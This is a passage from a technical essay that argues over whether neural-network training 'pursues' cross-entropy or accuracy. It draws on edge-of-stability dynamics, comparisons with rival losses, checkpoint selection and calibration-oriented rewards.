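Real training takes finite steps, so even replacing the total loss with a function of it makes a difference. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) discusses a method that divides each gradient by the current loss, which amounts to gradient descent on the log of the loss. For a linear classifier on separable data, this method shrinks the gap between the normalized margin and its maximum as 1/t after t steps, instead of 1/log t with ordinary gradient descent. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps reduce the gap to 0.000001 rather than 0.07.

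Larger steps can also change the path. Suppose the loss along one direction is Sx²/2, where S is the curvature. A step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηS)x, so if S exceeds 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe a run with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts this threshold at 200. The highest curvature reached the threshold after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss rose. But the swings moved the network towards weights where the curvature was lower, and the loss then started falling again. For the rest of the run, the highest curvature hovered around the threshold.

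The average path of such a run differs from that of continuous descent. Under an assumption about the shape of the loss, *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this average path as descent on the loss within the region where the curvature stays below 2/η. Replacing L with log L multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/L, which moves this boundary. With finite steps, the path therefore depends on curvature as well as on the ranking that L provides. This complicates the second premise but doesn't support its rival, because finite steps give accuracy no special role.

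### Other candidates

Some quantities that are not functions of the total cross-entropy also fit much of the evidence. The table compares four of them with cross-entropy on two inputs, one that appears once, labeled A, and one that appears ten times, labeled A eight times and B twice. Each entry is the gap between the logits of A and B that minimizes the quantity.

| Quantity to minimize | One A label | Eight A labels and two B labels |
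|---|---|---|
| Error of the highest-scoring class | Any positive gap | Any positive gap |
| Error of sampled answers | As wide as possible | As wide as possible |
| Exponential loss, exp(−margin) | As wide as possible | 0.69 |
| Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities | As wide as possible | 1.39 |
| Cross-entropy | As wide as possible | 1.39 |

Logit growth on the first input rules out only the error of the highest-scoring class as what training pursues. Soudry and colleagues point out that exponential loss and cross-entropy lead a linear classifier to the same boundary on separable data, even though the two losses behave very differently when the classes overlap. A run that keeps returning to a gap of 1.39 on the second input leaves only cross-entropy and the Brier score as candidates. Confident mistakes would distinguish these two, because cross-entropy's gradient is largest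 on them and the Brier score's is close to zero.

The smoothed normalized margin is another candidate, since Lyu and Li proved that it never falls once a homogeneous network has a low enough training loss. But it explains logit growth poorly, because scaling up all the weights by the same factor leaves the normalized margin itself unchanged.

Showing that cross-entropy explains training better than accuracy does is therefore not enough to establish that training pursues cross-entropy. The third premise requires a comparison with every serious candidate, which surplus pressure alone doesn't provide. Reading the program would show which gradient the updates use, but then the triviality objection would apply again, because we can learn that without the experiments.

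### Choosing epoch 50 or epoch 4,000

People usually choose which weights to keep from a training run instead of automatically using the last ones. Among the six epochs reported for the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, validation loss is lowest at epoch 50 and validation error is lowest at epoch 4,000. The updates are the same whichever epoch is chosen, but the network from epoch 4,000 makes 350 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images. Soudry and colleagues recommend choosing by error, and advise against relying on validation loss or a plateau in the training loss to decide when to stop.

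A defender of the argument can reply that descent on cross-entropy produced all six candidates. The network from epoch 4,000 also has the lowest training loss among them, so selection by accuracy and descent on training cross-entropy favor the same network here.

Training loss can keep falling while test error rises late in training, as in the noisy-label simulation by Wu and colleagues. A team that chooses weights by accuracy must then reject those with a lower training loss. Stopping early has a similar effect to adding a penalty on large weights. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that every early-stopped run has a corresponding penalized solution. The two weight vectors are within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

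People also use validation accuracy to choose the learning rate, the amount of weight decay and sometimes the loss itself, and these choices affect every later update. The whole procedure can therefore pursue validation accuracy even if each update lowers only the training loss.

### If good probabilities were the aim

The argument's conclusion sounds like a criticism only if people wanted accuracy. For a team that wants good probabilities, cross-entropy hasn't replaced any other aim. The team may prefer a classifier with 90% accuracy to one with 100% if the less accurate one's probabilities fit the labels better, and it has reason to want a gap of 1.39 on the input with mixed labels.

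Whether to train for answers or for probabilities is a design choice, and a small change in the reward can turn one into the other. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model trained by reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on one option, so the model was instead trained on that reward minus the probability it had stated for its answer. On the input with mixed labels, a model that gives A a probability of p earns an average of 0.8 − p for answering A, and 0.2 − (1 − p), or p − 0.8, for answering B. The two are equal only at p = 0.8, where training on average stops changing p. On average, training with this reward follows the gradient of the Brier score. In three runs, accuracy was within a point of what supervised training achieved, and calibration error was lower each time.

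But long training on the same examples can fail even for a team that wants probabilities. In the CIFAR-10 run, validation cross-entropy more than doubled while training cross-entropy kept falling. The third premise applies here too, because cross-entropy on the training examples favored different changes from cross-entropy on new examples, and the updates followed the training examples. So by its own standard, the argument shows at most that this kind of training pursues cross-entropy on the training set.

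Training that never repeats an example is an exception, and language-model pretraining comes close to it. When no example repeats, each gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss on new examples from the same source. The updates can therefore be said to pursue low cross-entropy on that source, as far as the optimizer allows.

### Choosing between the two justifications

The first justification for cross-entropy treats it as a stand-in for accuracy, and the second treats it as a measure of how well the network's probabilities fit the data. The second explains more of cross-entropy's behavior. For example, cross-entropy rewards shrinking the gap on the mixed-label input from 3 to 1.39. This doesn't change accuracy, since the prediction is A at both gaps, but it makes the probabilities fit the data better.

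Good probabilities also bring good accuracy with them. Wu and colleagues show that when the labels follow a logistic model,

excess error ≤ 2√C ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value on new data, and C is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. A classifier with nearly correct probabilities is therefore nearly as accurate as possible. The reverse isn't true, since scaling up the logits can ruin a classifier's probabilities without changing its accuracy.

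The first justification still better describes what many teams want, judging by how they choose checkpoints and report results. It also explains why they may reasonably accept poor probabilities in return for fewer mistakes.

Neither justification supports endless training on the same examples. Once a network fits every label, lowering its training cross-entropy can't improve its training accuracy. Pushing the probability of each observed label towards 1 also no longer estimates the true probabilities well, unless the labels are certain. Training further needs another justification, such as a theory of margins or measured accuracy on new examples.

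### The senses in which the conclusion holds

Ordinary training pursues cross-entropy in the gradient sense, but the program's code is enough to establish that. The argument from the pressures is more useful in the end-state sense, because the update rule alone doesn't show where training ends up. Full descent does tend towards low cross-entropy on its training data, and the one-weight classifier shows that this can lower training accuracy. The evidence from surplus pressure supports the end-state conclusion but doesn't rule out every rival explanation, and the optimizer and any penalties also help determine the end state.

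In the selection sense, the conclusion holds only if each update counts as selecting among small changes to the weights. It doesn't hold for the final choice of network when a team chooses by accuracy. In the purpose sense, the third premise is false, because a team can use a loss that keeps exerting pressure on the network after it reaches the accuracy the team wanted. The team may tolerate the extra pressure because that pressure does no harm or helps on new data, so larger logits aren't evidence that anyone wanted them.
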